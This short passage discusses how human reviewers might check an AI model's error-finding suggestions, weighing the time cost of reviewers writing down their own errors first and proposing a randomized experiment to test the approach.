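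Reviewers could write down the errors they find before they see the AI model's suggestions. They would still search for errors on their own, but they would have less time to check the suggestions, so this might not help overall when the model is much better than the reviewer at finding errors. A developer could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to see the suggestions first, last or not at all, giving everyone the same total time, and carefully checking a random sample of the outputs from each group.
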